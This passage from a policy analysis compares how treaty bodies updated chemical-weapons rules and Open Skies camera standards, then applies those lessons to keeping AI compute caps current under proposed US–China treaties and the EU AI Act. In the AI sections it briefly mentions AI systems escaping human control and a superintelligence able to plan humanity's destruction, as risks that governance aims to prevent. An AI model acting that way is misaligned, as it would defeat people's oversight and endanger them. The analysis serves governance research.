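Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision ran counter to the convention and did not spell out which chemicals it banned, TASS reported. He put the number of such substances at about 10,000, many of them used in farming and medicine. The complaint about vagueness is weaker than it sounds, because the decision expressly leaves other permitted uses unaffected, such as anaesthesia in hospitals. Police forces do have to work out whether the decision covers a particular spray, but the board's distinction between these chemicals and tear gas helps them a fair amount.

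The complaint about the treaty's meaning is more serious. A single vote against would have blocked a formal amendment, and ten states voted against this decision. Critics can therefore argue that the majority used an "understanding" to obtain an amendment it could not have passed. CBW Events gives them some support, since it explains that negotiators deliberately left some of the convention's terms ambiguous, including "law enforcement", because they needed to do so to reach consensus on the whole text.

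Supporters could answer that the decision only applied the existing rule that a chemical's type and quantity must suit its purpose. If police cannot spray a chemical without a serious risk of killing the people they are trying to rescue, its type does not suit law enforcement. The board's evidence makes this a reasonable reading, but it does not settle the legal question. A government might accept the board's findings and still think that a risky rescue is lawful when the alternative is a massacre.

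The decision's supporters disagreed about what they had adopted. In *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021), the Swiss government announced that the states had voted for such use to "be forbidden in national law enforcement". South Korea, one of the 52 co-sponsors listed by the OPCW (2021), told the Conference that the decision created no obligations and only identified a common understanding. Under the law of treaties, later agreements between the parties count in interpreting a treaty, but a decision that ten parties voted against is hard to call an agreement of the parties.

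### Voting and consensus

The Conference needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. The table's figures for the June 2018 vote on identifying attackers in Syria are from SIPRI, and its 2021 figures are from the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021).

| Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed | Votes needed if abstentions counted |
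|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying attackers, 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 | 88 |
| Chemicals acting on the nervous system, 2021 | 85 | 10 | 33 | 64 | 86 |
| Budget for 2022–2023 | 102 | 12 | 18 | 76 | 88 |
| Annual report for 2020 | 93 | 12 | 18 | 70 | 82 |

If abstentions had counted, the decision on the nervous system would have failed by one vote and the 2018 decision by six. The 85 states that voted in favour in 2021 were fewer than half of the convention's members. But many abstentions were not judgements on the science. Quinn reports that several states abstained from every vote that week because they objected to voting at all. Pakistan's ambassador warned that a lack of consensus would produce only "politicization and hollow grandstanding".

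China has continued to make this complaint. In November 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) quoted the diplomat Wang Daxue as saying that members talked to each other less and increasingly called for votes by default. The concern is fair, but requiring consensus would give each of 193 governments a veto. Under that rule, the states would probably have kept debating the nervous system chemicals in 2021, as they had since the siege.

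The possibility of a vote may have helped produce the consensus on Novichoks. Russia had lost the 2018 vote heavily and had failed to get its own proposal through the Council, so it had reason to expect that the Conference would pass the joint proposal over its objection, and it could gain more by bargaining. Bargaining also gave the sponsors something a vote could not, which was Russia's acceptance of the listing of agents that Soviet chemists had invented.

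In 2021 the majority adopted the decision even though Iran and Russia, the states it most needed to persuade, voted against it. The American government's *Condition 10(C) Report* explains that the United States pursued the decision partly because it feared that both countries were developing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

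## Replacing approved equipment: Open Skies moves from film to digital cameras

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. In 2010 the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), which meets in Vienna, agreed that digital cameras could replace the film cameras on those aircraft. This case concerned outdated inspection equipment, whereas most of the other bodies' hard cases concerned new weapons or chemicals.

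The Soviet Union dismissed the idea of Open Skies flights as espionage in 1955, and President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. By the time the United States signed the treaty in 1992, most analysts expected the flights to add little to what satellites already showed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The flights were more useful to the many members without satellites. Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights, which was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Each flight carries people from the observing and observed countries, and both countries receive the images.

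### Thirty centimetres

Article IV of the *Treaty on Open Skies* allows four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each. Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which a viewer can tell them apart.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Panoramic and framing cameras | 30 cm |
| Video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared line scanners, which record heat | 50 cm |
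| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m |

*The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) explains that the negotiators wanted observers to be able to identify a military vehicle but not to study details such as a tank's antenna. Every sensor also had to be commercially available to all members.

The treaty did not limit the quality of a camera's lens. A country with a sharper camera had to fly it higher, until it could see no better than 30 centimetres. In June 1992 the OSCC settled how to work out that height in its Decision Number Three, which the Dutch government published in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002). The aircraft made at least five passes over a target of black and white bars painted or laid out on the ground. Analysts then looked at the developed negative and found the narrowest bars they could still separate. For each pass they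 calculated:

minimum height = height flown × (30 ÷ width of narrowest visible bar in cm) × (0.4 ÷ contrast of the target)^0.45

The last term corrects for the fact that strongly contrasting bars are easier to see than most real objects. Suppose an aircraft at 2,000 metres photographs a target with a contrast of 0.6, and the narrowest visible bars are 40 centimetres wide. The minimum height is 2,000 × 0.75 × 0.83, or about 1,250 metres. If a better camera on the same pass separated bars of 20 centimetres, its minimum height would be about 2,500 metres. The average over all the passes became the certified minimum.

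The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) then required pilots to add the height of the highest ground along each leg of the route and adjust for temperature and air pressure, which affect an altimeter. If air traffic rules required the aircraft to fly at a standard altitude, the resolution could differ from 30 centimetres by up to 5 centimetres. The country under observation could therefore check the limit during a flight by making sure the aircraft did not fly too low.

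### Why digital images needed new rules

This method relied on the fact that nobody can improve the resolution of a film negative once it has been developed. With digital cameras, software can sharpen an image long after the flight. *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty* (Orych, 2015) describes how the OSCC's sensor experts dealt with this problem.

Some of the leading digital cameras were line scanners, which build up a picture strip by strip as the aircraft moves. Many had two rows of detectors, offset by half a pixel, and combining their output almost doubled the resolution. An aircraft flying at the height certified for 30-centimetre resolution might therefore have taken images with a resolution close to 15 centimetres. The experts found no physical way to confirm that an operator had switched this feature off. They eventually banned all line scanners for visible light, because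 even those without the offset rows needed complicated processing that was hard to control.

Other suspicions proved unfounded. Some cameras stitch together pictures from several lenses, and the experts wondered whether the image was sharper where the pictures overlapped. Polish researchers had almost 110 people examine images of test targets, which gave more than 2,000 estimates of minimum height, and found no difference. American experts did similar work on cameras that record colour through a mosaic of tiny filters, and found that the software that fills in the missing colours had no significant effect on resolution. The commission allowed both designs.

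### Five years of tests

Members revived the sensor group in 2005, after more than seven years of inactivity. Its rules on video cameras, infrared scanners and recording media were all due to expire that December, so members had to rewrite them before then. Kodak soon created a second deadline by announcing that it would stop making two of the three films it produced for Open Skies, according to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010).

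| Date | What the OSCC adopted |
|---|---|
| October 1994 | First rules on video cameras, infrared scanners and data recording |
| 2005 | Use of DVDs and hard drives; a common file format for images |
| 2007 | Revised rules on infrared sensors |
| May 2010 | Revised rules on video cameras, which admitted digital cameras |
| About the start of June 2010 | Rules on processing digital images |

The group tried out procedures before writing them down. Members tested infrared targets in joint trials in Turkey and Sardinia. In 2008 they spent a week questioning seven camera manufacturers, and the Americans flew several digital sensors over a test target at an air base in Ohio and gave everyone the data. A conversation in Turkey with a Polish professor, Wieslav Debski, led to a way of testing infrared sensors with targets that cost a tenth as much.

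No legislature had to ratify the result, because Article X, in the text published by the Government of Canada, says that updates to sensors are not amendments, although every member must accept them. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) reports that the commission classed the new digital cameras as video cameras. The treaty's wording probably explains why the commission put cameras that take still pictures in this category. An annex required experts to measure the resolution of ordinary cameras on the "original film negative" but left the method for video cameras to the commission.

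Scott Simmons presented the sensor group's report in June 2010 and announced that all the digital decisions were complete and that the treaty was now "Faster-Better-Cheaper". The cost of recording media had indeed fallen more than a thousandfold, but the first digital mission was still four years away. Experts had more work to do on copying and erasing data. From January 2011 to July 2012 the OSCC could not take any decisions because Greece and Turkey disagreed about how to list Cyprus's application for membership on the agenda.

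### A camera with forty lenses

Before an aircraft can fly missions with a new sensor, other members have the right to examine both. Their experts inspect the equipment on the ground, watch it work over the test target and help to write a report that sets the minimum height. The aircraft cannot fly missions until the countries taking part agree on the report. Digital cameras made this process longer, because the owner now had to run extensive flight tests, hand over software documentation, hold a rehearsal for the other members and answer their remaining questions at a further meeting before certification.

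The commission also had to prevent cheating after certification. At the end of a digital mission, the crew seals the storage devices for the trip to a processing station. Experts from both countries watch the staff convert the images into the agreed format, copy them and erase everything else.

Russia was the first to put a digital camera, the OSDCAM 4060, through certification, in September 2013. A small Moscow company built it from commercially available lenses and sensor chips. It had forty lenses in four sets, and the sets for ordinary colour photographs had certified heights of roughly 1,100, 3,400 and 6,600 metres. Fifty-eight experts from 22 countries attended the certification, which Orych calls "slightly problematic" but ultimately a success.

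The United States then took eight months to sign the certification document. According to Spitzer, some American agencies were suspicious of how much the camera could reveal. Other officials argued that 30 centimetres was the same limit on a digital sensor as on film, and they prevailed. Russia flew the first digital mission over Poland in July 2014.

### The American objections

The dispute resumed in 2016, when Russia asked to put digital sensors on a larger aircraft, the Tu-154. On 2 March Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that digital techniques gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, bases and ports, according to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*. The Stimson Center reported a similar complaint from Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command.

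The officers were right that digital cameras offered more than film. Members had mostly used black-and-white film, and the new cameras added colour and near-infrared light, which can expose camouflage made of cut branches because dying leaves reflect near-infrared differently from living ones. Analysts could also search and compare the images by computer. The 30-centimetre limit applied only to resolution and did not cover these improvements, so the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes too far when it says that the change brought no additional capabilities.

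But this was a weak reason to refuse certification. The United States had helped to write the rules that allowed colour and near-infrared imaging, which any member could use. Commercial satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres were already on sale. VOA at first claimed in a fact-checking article that the Russian sensors violated the treaty, but its editors reconsidered after a reader wrote in.

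Some of the discomfort arose because Russia had moved faster than the United States. An American had chaired the sensor group, and in a statement reproduced in Inside Defense's *Open Skies*, the US government promised to adopt digital sensors and urged other members to hurry. The US programme then ran into budget problems. The Pentagon did not award a contract for digital cameras until February 2016, and in 2019 Spitzer still expected their certification to be a year or more away.

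Russia got its certification in June 2016. Sergei Ryzhkov, a Russian official quoted by Russian Aviation, said that Russia had carried out about 300 flight and ground tests over three years and that 64 experts from 22 countries had come to check the results. In September 2018 the United States hesitated again, over two new Tu-214 aircraft with the same camera. Every other delegation present signed on 11 September, and the United States signed on 26 September without explaining the delay. It never publicly gave a technical reason to think that the cameras' resolution was finer than 30 centimetres.

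### A fixed limit and replaceable equipment

The digital update worked partly because the treaty limited camera performance but left the choice of equipment open. Experts could debate detectors and software without reopening the question of how much one country should see of another. Joint tests also gave delegates measurements to base their arguments on, and suspicious delegates could take their own.

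Meeting the treaty's resolution limit was not enough to get an infrared camera certified. Germany fitted its new Open Skies aircraft with one that would resolve about 90 to 130 centimetres, much coarser than the 50 centimetres the treaty allowed. Germany still could not certify it, because the old testing rules covered line scanners, a different technology, and were no longer in force, so the commission needed to adopt a new decision. In 2018 the US Congress barred spending on American participation in any vote to approve infrared or radar sensors unless the president certified that Russia was complying fully with the treaty. President Trump signed the law but suggested that he could set such conditions aside.

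Digital cameras and infrared sensors differed in what would happen if the members did nothing. Without digital cameras, every country that relied on film would eventually have had to stop flying its own missions, so even a government with doubts had a reason to agree. Nobody had ever certified an infrared sensor, so a government could block new rules for them without losing anything it was using. The expiry dates pushed the members back to work in 2005, but if a rule expires during a political quarrel, the members may not agree on a replacement.

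### Flight restrictions and withdrawal

The worst disputes in the OSCC were about where aircraft could fly. From 2010 Russia refused flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia that Russia had recognised as a state. The treaty bars flights that close to a non-member's border, but every other member regarded Abkhazia as part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty. The disagreement was over Abkhazia's status, which sensor experts could not settle.

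In June 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a flight of that length could photograph up to 98 per cent of the region. Spitzer thought this possible only with a panoramic camera flown at about 10 kilometres under a nearly cloudless sky, though in good weather one flight could cover most known military sites. The planned American digital cameras would have covered less, because they were to photograph a strip at most 18.9 kilometres wide. A 500-kilometre flight would have covered at most 9,450 square kilometres, or about 62 per cent of Kaliningrad.

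Both sides could cite the treaty's text, which allowed a separate flight distance for some detached territories within 600 kilometres of the mainland but also required each country to ensure "effective observation of its entire territory". The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in June 2017. It then shortened Russian flights over Hawaii and closed some airfields to Russian crews, and Russia closed three of its own to the Americans.

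No observation flights took place in 2018 because Georgia would not accept a yearly allocation that included a Russian flight over its territory. The treaty said that if members could not agree on a country's allocation within three weeks, the previous year's would stand. The flights stopped anyway, so a default written into a treaty may not help if governments do not act on it.

The commission had some successes. The Congressional Research Service notes that it resolved several American complaints about Russian restrictions, and in 2016 the United States opened its remaining islands to flights after repeated Russian requests. But the United States left the treaty in November 2020. In January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw too, though it might reconsider if the United States was willing to return, according to the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic*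 (2021). The Biden administration told allies that rejoining could "send the wrong message to Russia" while the violations continued, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US Air Force moved its two Open Skies aircraft to a base in Arizona in May and June 2021 and retired them. Russia completed its withdrawal that December.

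## Keeping limits on AI current: the task and the proposed bodies

Several proposals would limit AI with a compute threshold, a cap on the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. The cap becomes less restrictive over time even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the calculations needed fall about sixfold a year. At that rate, one year after a treaty begins, a developer who stays within the cap could train a model that would have needed six times the permitted computation at the start.

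After t years without an update, the cap has loosened by a factor of 6^t. The table compares this with the time earlier bodies took to do their work. Its last column assumes a slower rate of threefold a year, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes from research published in 2024.

| Time without an update | What took about that long | Loosening at sixfold a year | Loosening at threefold a year |
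|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The longest permitted START session on an urgent compliance concern | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | The JCIC's arrangements for the RS-24, counted from its first test | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 months | The listing of Novichoks, from proposal to entry into force | 20 times | 6 times |
| 4 years | The SCC's talks on theatre missile defences | 1,300 times | 81 times |

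If a body revised the cap every six months, the cap would never be out of date by more than a factor of about 2.4. If the body took as long as the SCC, the cap would be almost irrelevant to the models it was meant to prevent. The SCC's delay did little technical harm because the THAAD interceptor was still years from service, but AI developers release new models far more often than armies introduce new interceptors.

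Progress varies over time and between kinds of model, though these figures assume it is steady and equal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They worry more about such jumps than about average progress because jumps give little warning.

A treaty might also slow the research. Researchers test new methods by training models, so they could run fewer experiments under a cap on training, and some proposals would ban the research outright. If a treaty cut the rate to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would loosen only about fivefold in four years. But AI systems that do more of the research could push the rate above sixfold.

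Anthropic, a leading developer, has given some evidence that algorithms matter this much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. The company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would have missed them. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a cap on it would restrict developers, though by less each year.

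### A thirty-day power and a veto

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think building it with current methods could cause human extinction, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt such a treaty.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit slightly below what some leading models of 2025 needed. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would not be overseen. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

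Two institutions would run the treaty. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, handles inspections and proposes changes to technical definitions. Each Council member can veto what the technical body decides. But if waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the computer clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval.

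Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. The Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³, and every party has to obey. A month later the Council votes, and China refuses. The limit goes back to 10²⁴, but the new method still works, so a developer can now legally train a model that used to take 10²⁵. The thirty-day power solves the problem of delay, but if the two governments disagree, the old limit returns, as it would have under the missile treaties.

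Article III of the draft does not specify whether a Council member could veto an emergency change during the thirty days, or whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on the thirty-first day. A Director-General who kept doing so would be hard to remove, because the Council can recall one only by consensus. A government that objected could, however, refuse to agree to the next budget.

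The government that lost the vote could also respond forcefully, because runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. After the Chinese veto, American inspectors could refuse every run above 10²³, and Chinese inspectors could retaliate by refusing American runs. The veto would then be much weaker than it appears, but a dispute over one number might stop most of the large-scale training that the treaty allows.

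The draft also lists approved training methods, and runs above 10²² may use only those. A law-abiding developer could not use a more efficient method at that scale until the technical body added it to the list. This is probably the draft's best protection against a cap that loosens by itself, because a new method stays off the list if the body does nothing. The list would not stop anyone from using the method in smaller runs or in secret.

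The draft sets much shorter deadlines for compliance disputes than its predecessors. A party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten. But a challenge inspection requires consensus in the Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. The draft is weaker here than the chemical convention, which gives every member the right to request one.

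### When a lower limit becomes hard to check

Even if the Council always agreed, it might be unable to keep lowering the cap. To offset gains of sixfold a year, it would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²², the level below which developers need not report anything, in about two years and seven months, and to about 8 × 10²⁰ within four years. If gains were threefold a year, the cap would reach 10²² in a little over four years.

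The cap also depends on the hardware rule. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes it impractical to break the cap with unmonitored equipment. If the Council lowered the cap sixfold after a year, the same chips could reach the new cap in about four months. The Council would then have to reduce the size of unmonitored clusters it allows too, and small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to locate data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

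This is their main reason for restricting research as well as computation. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Missile negotiators had an easier task because better guidance systems did not make silos smaller and therefore harder to monitor.

### Who decides when to loosen the limits

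Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks instead at how limits might end. Most people who propose limits expect them to end one day, but governments may hesitate to sign if they cannot see how. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the ABM Treaty and START, specified conditions that would end it completely. They mostly dealt with what happens when one state wants to leave.

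Finke recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period. The parties would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period it would specify the conditions under which developers could safely go further. A government could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up.

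A good condition would have to measure whether the danger had fallen, which is difficult if companies stand to gain from meeting it, because they would try to satisfy the condition even if doing so didn't serve its purpose. Other people might try to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe. An expert council could judge the evidence, but Finke expects governments to disagree with it about which risks matter and how much caution is sensible. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about AI systems that escape human control. The council could instead check off a list of specific research problems, though somebody would still have to choose problems whose solution would make AI safe.

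A cap on computation would loosen in effect during the fixed period because, as Finke accepts, better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under it. If the organisation took two years to write its conditions, gains of sixfold a year would loosen the cap by a factor of 36. If it then raised the cap tenfold, the total increase would be 360-fold, though the governments would have decided only on the tenfold rise. An organisation that can relax limits therefore also needs the power to tighten them, even just to keep their effect constant.

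### Rules that run on the chips

Another approach would build the rules into the hardware. *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. An international body would approve the design, oversee production, keep a register of chips and data centres, and decide which chips were relevant to AI.

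Aarne and Petrie argue that governments should monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds for chips, since any threshold will be imperfect. They consider requiring either consensus or a supermajority among a group of approvers to update the rules that the chips enforce. Updates could expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. The fallback would avoid the gap that expiry dates left in the Open Skies rules on infrared cameras. Governments would probably negotiate hard over the baseline, since any government that preferred it to a proposed update could wait for the existing rules to expire.

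Each government would also have to trust that its rival had not hidden a weakness in the design. One solution is to build in two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device in a batch that contained 1,000 of them.

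This takes longer than changing a number in a treaty. Scher and colleagues think that chips secure enough for governments to monitor remotely could take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at the data centres.

### The European Union's adjustable threshold

The European Union already has a threshold that officials can change. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents.

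Article 51 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the figure when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. It does so by a delegated act, which does not need the full legislative process. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. At a rate of sixfold a year, the threshold would loosen by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six, on top of any loosening while the Commission prepared the change.

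A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office on which models pose a systemic risk. The panel can also issue a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can then apply the extra duties to it even if it is below the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. These two exceptions make an outdated threshold matter less, because the threshold is only a starting point for deciding which models are subject to the extra duties.

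European governments had good reasons to delegate this decision that Washington and Beijing would not have. The threshold triggers duties but does not ban anything, much as the Schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention trigger declarations and inspections. EU members also share a parliament and a court that can correct the Commission. The Act is therefore better evidence that legislatures will delegate the power to set a number like this than that two rival powers would. It does not show that officials will change the number in time.

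### Defaults and vetoes

| Proposal or law | Who advises | Who decides | What happens by default | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lowering the cap in an emergency | Coalition Technical Body | Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council | The old cap returns | The United States or China |
| Finke, relaxing the limits | Possibly experts | A new organisation writes the conditions | The limits last for a fixed period | States keep a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances |
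| Aarne and Petrie, updating rules on chips | An international body | A group of approvers, or a supermajority | Chips can fall back on baseline rules | Any approver, if the rule is consensus |
| EU AI Act, changing the threshold | Scientific panel; experts from member states | European Commission | The Commission's change takes effect | The European Parliament or the Council of the EU |

The rule that applies after a deadlock matters as much as the veto. When the old cap returns, a government that wants to train larger models has no reason to compromise, and its position improves every month as algorithms get better. Negotiators could change this incentive by keeping an emergency cut in force until both governments agreed to lift it. A government that wanted the higher cap would then have to persuade the other to restore it. But it might also refuse to sign a treaty in which one official's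 order could restrict its industry indefinitely.

### Is a new threshold a technical change?

Specialists with the power to cut a cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ could make illegal some training that had been legal the day before. New START did not let its commission affect substantive rights or obligations, so a similar change under that treaty would almost certainly have needed an amendment. American critics of New START objected to the commission's powers even though their government had a veto in it. They would have a stronger case against a Director-General who could restrict American companies for a month without asking anyone.

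Finke thinks sovereignty deserves particular weight in an AI treaty because governments are likely to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits more quickly than in other fields. If they cannot leave legally, they may cheat instead. This is a good argument for letting governments withdraw at short notice, but doing so also limits what a technical body can do, since a government that dislikes a new cap can threaten to leave.

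When they ratify the treaty, legislatures could limit how far the technical body may lower the cap, for example to a factor of three a year. With sixfold annual gains, the cap would still loosen, but by a factor of 16 over four years instead of 1,300. Alternatively, the treaty could lower the cap automatically every few months at a rate agreed in advance, unless both governments decided otherwise. Officials would then have no discretion that anyone could object to. The rate would be hard to choose, because after four years a schedule based on sixfold gains would produce a cap 16 times lower than one based on threefold gains. If the treaty assumed sixfold gains and the true rate was threefold, it would by then ban models much weaker than its drafters had intended.

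### Algorithms that nobody publishes

A technical body can only respond to advances it knows about. American satellites could detect the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a better training method may exist only as code inside one company. Kaplan remarked that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, which shows how little outsiders know even about how much computation a company uses, though this is easier to estimate than the quality of its algorithms.

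The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to overcome this by requiring developers to report all their training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. The technical body could also interview researchers, and the parties would protect whistleblowers. The number of people involved might be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But two or three people with an idea for a different kind of AI would be much harder to notice than a large project.

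Disclosure would create another problem, because the technical body has to pass everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing. A company that reported a more efficient method might be giving it to a foreign rival. In the 9M729 dispute, the United States withheld evidence to protect its sources. With AI, a government would have reason to withhold the advance itself, the information the body most needs to set the cap. The draft limits what inspectors may copy, which protects data more than ideas, because an inspector can remember how a method works.

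Secrets may not last long in any case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord found that Soviet spies had undermined the project's security, and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. If so, a rival would learn of many advances with or without a treaty, and companies would lose less by reporting them, though a body with no spies of its own would still learn of them later than most.

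### What nuclear history can and cannot teach

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies play a much larger part in developing AI, digital systems are hard to detect, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

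That defence works well for consultative bodies, provided they are not copied whole. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for their cap on training. But the kiloton did not change between 1974 and 1990, so the two governments had only to agree on how to measure it. With a cap on training, they would also have to keep deciding what the number should be. The missile commissions had very little practice at this, since they mostly dealt with weapons whose size did not change during the discussions.

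The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match. It regulates a civilian industry and combines a general ban with lists that its members can update. The AI draft has a similar structure. Article I bans superintelligence by any means, while adjustable thresholds determine which training runs need approval and which are prohibited, so an outdated threshold would not make superintelligence legal. But while chemists can test whether a substance is toxic, nobody could safely wait for proof that an AI is superintelligent, which the draft defines as capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft instead presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the general ban again depends on the thresholds.

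Countries may also reject limits they consider unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so Beijing could see a freeze in the same way. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, so Washington might think it unfair too. Each later change to the cap could revive the argument about fairness, since it would affect the two countries' companies differently.

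### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on AI but have no agreed limits to keep current. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place during a round of trade consultations in the United States. During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

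The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), match closely, except that the Chinese version refers to AI throughout.

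The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the talks to lead both sides to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents. But ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. The SCC's founding memorandum at least covered staffing and regular sessions.

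According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Russia had also been in talks with China and the United States about restricting AI in nuclear arsenals, according to a press report cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Trump still opposed wider rules, however, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had taken opposite positions.

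The incident channel could become a place to clear up doubts, as the SCC was in the 1970s, if the governments give it staff and use it. The exchange of testing methods may matter more for keeping future limits current. Negotiators would need a threshold based on computation mainly because they have no trusted way to measure what a model can do. Joint tests gave the Open Skies delegates trusted measurements of what cameras could do. American and Chinese specialists who had tested the same models in the same way might eventually be able to write limits on dangerous abilities, which would not loosen whenever somebody improved an algorithm. They would still have to test a model after training it, when it might already be dangerous or easy to steal.
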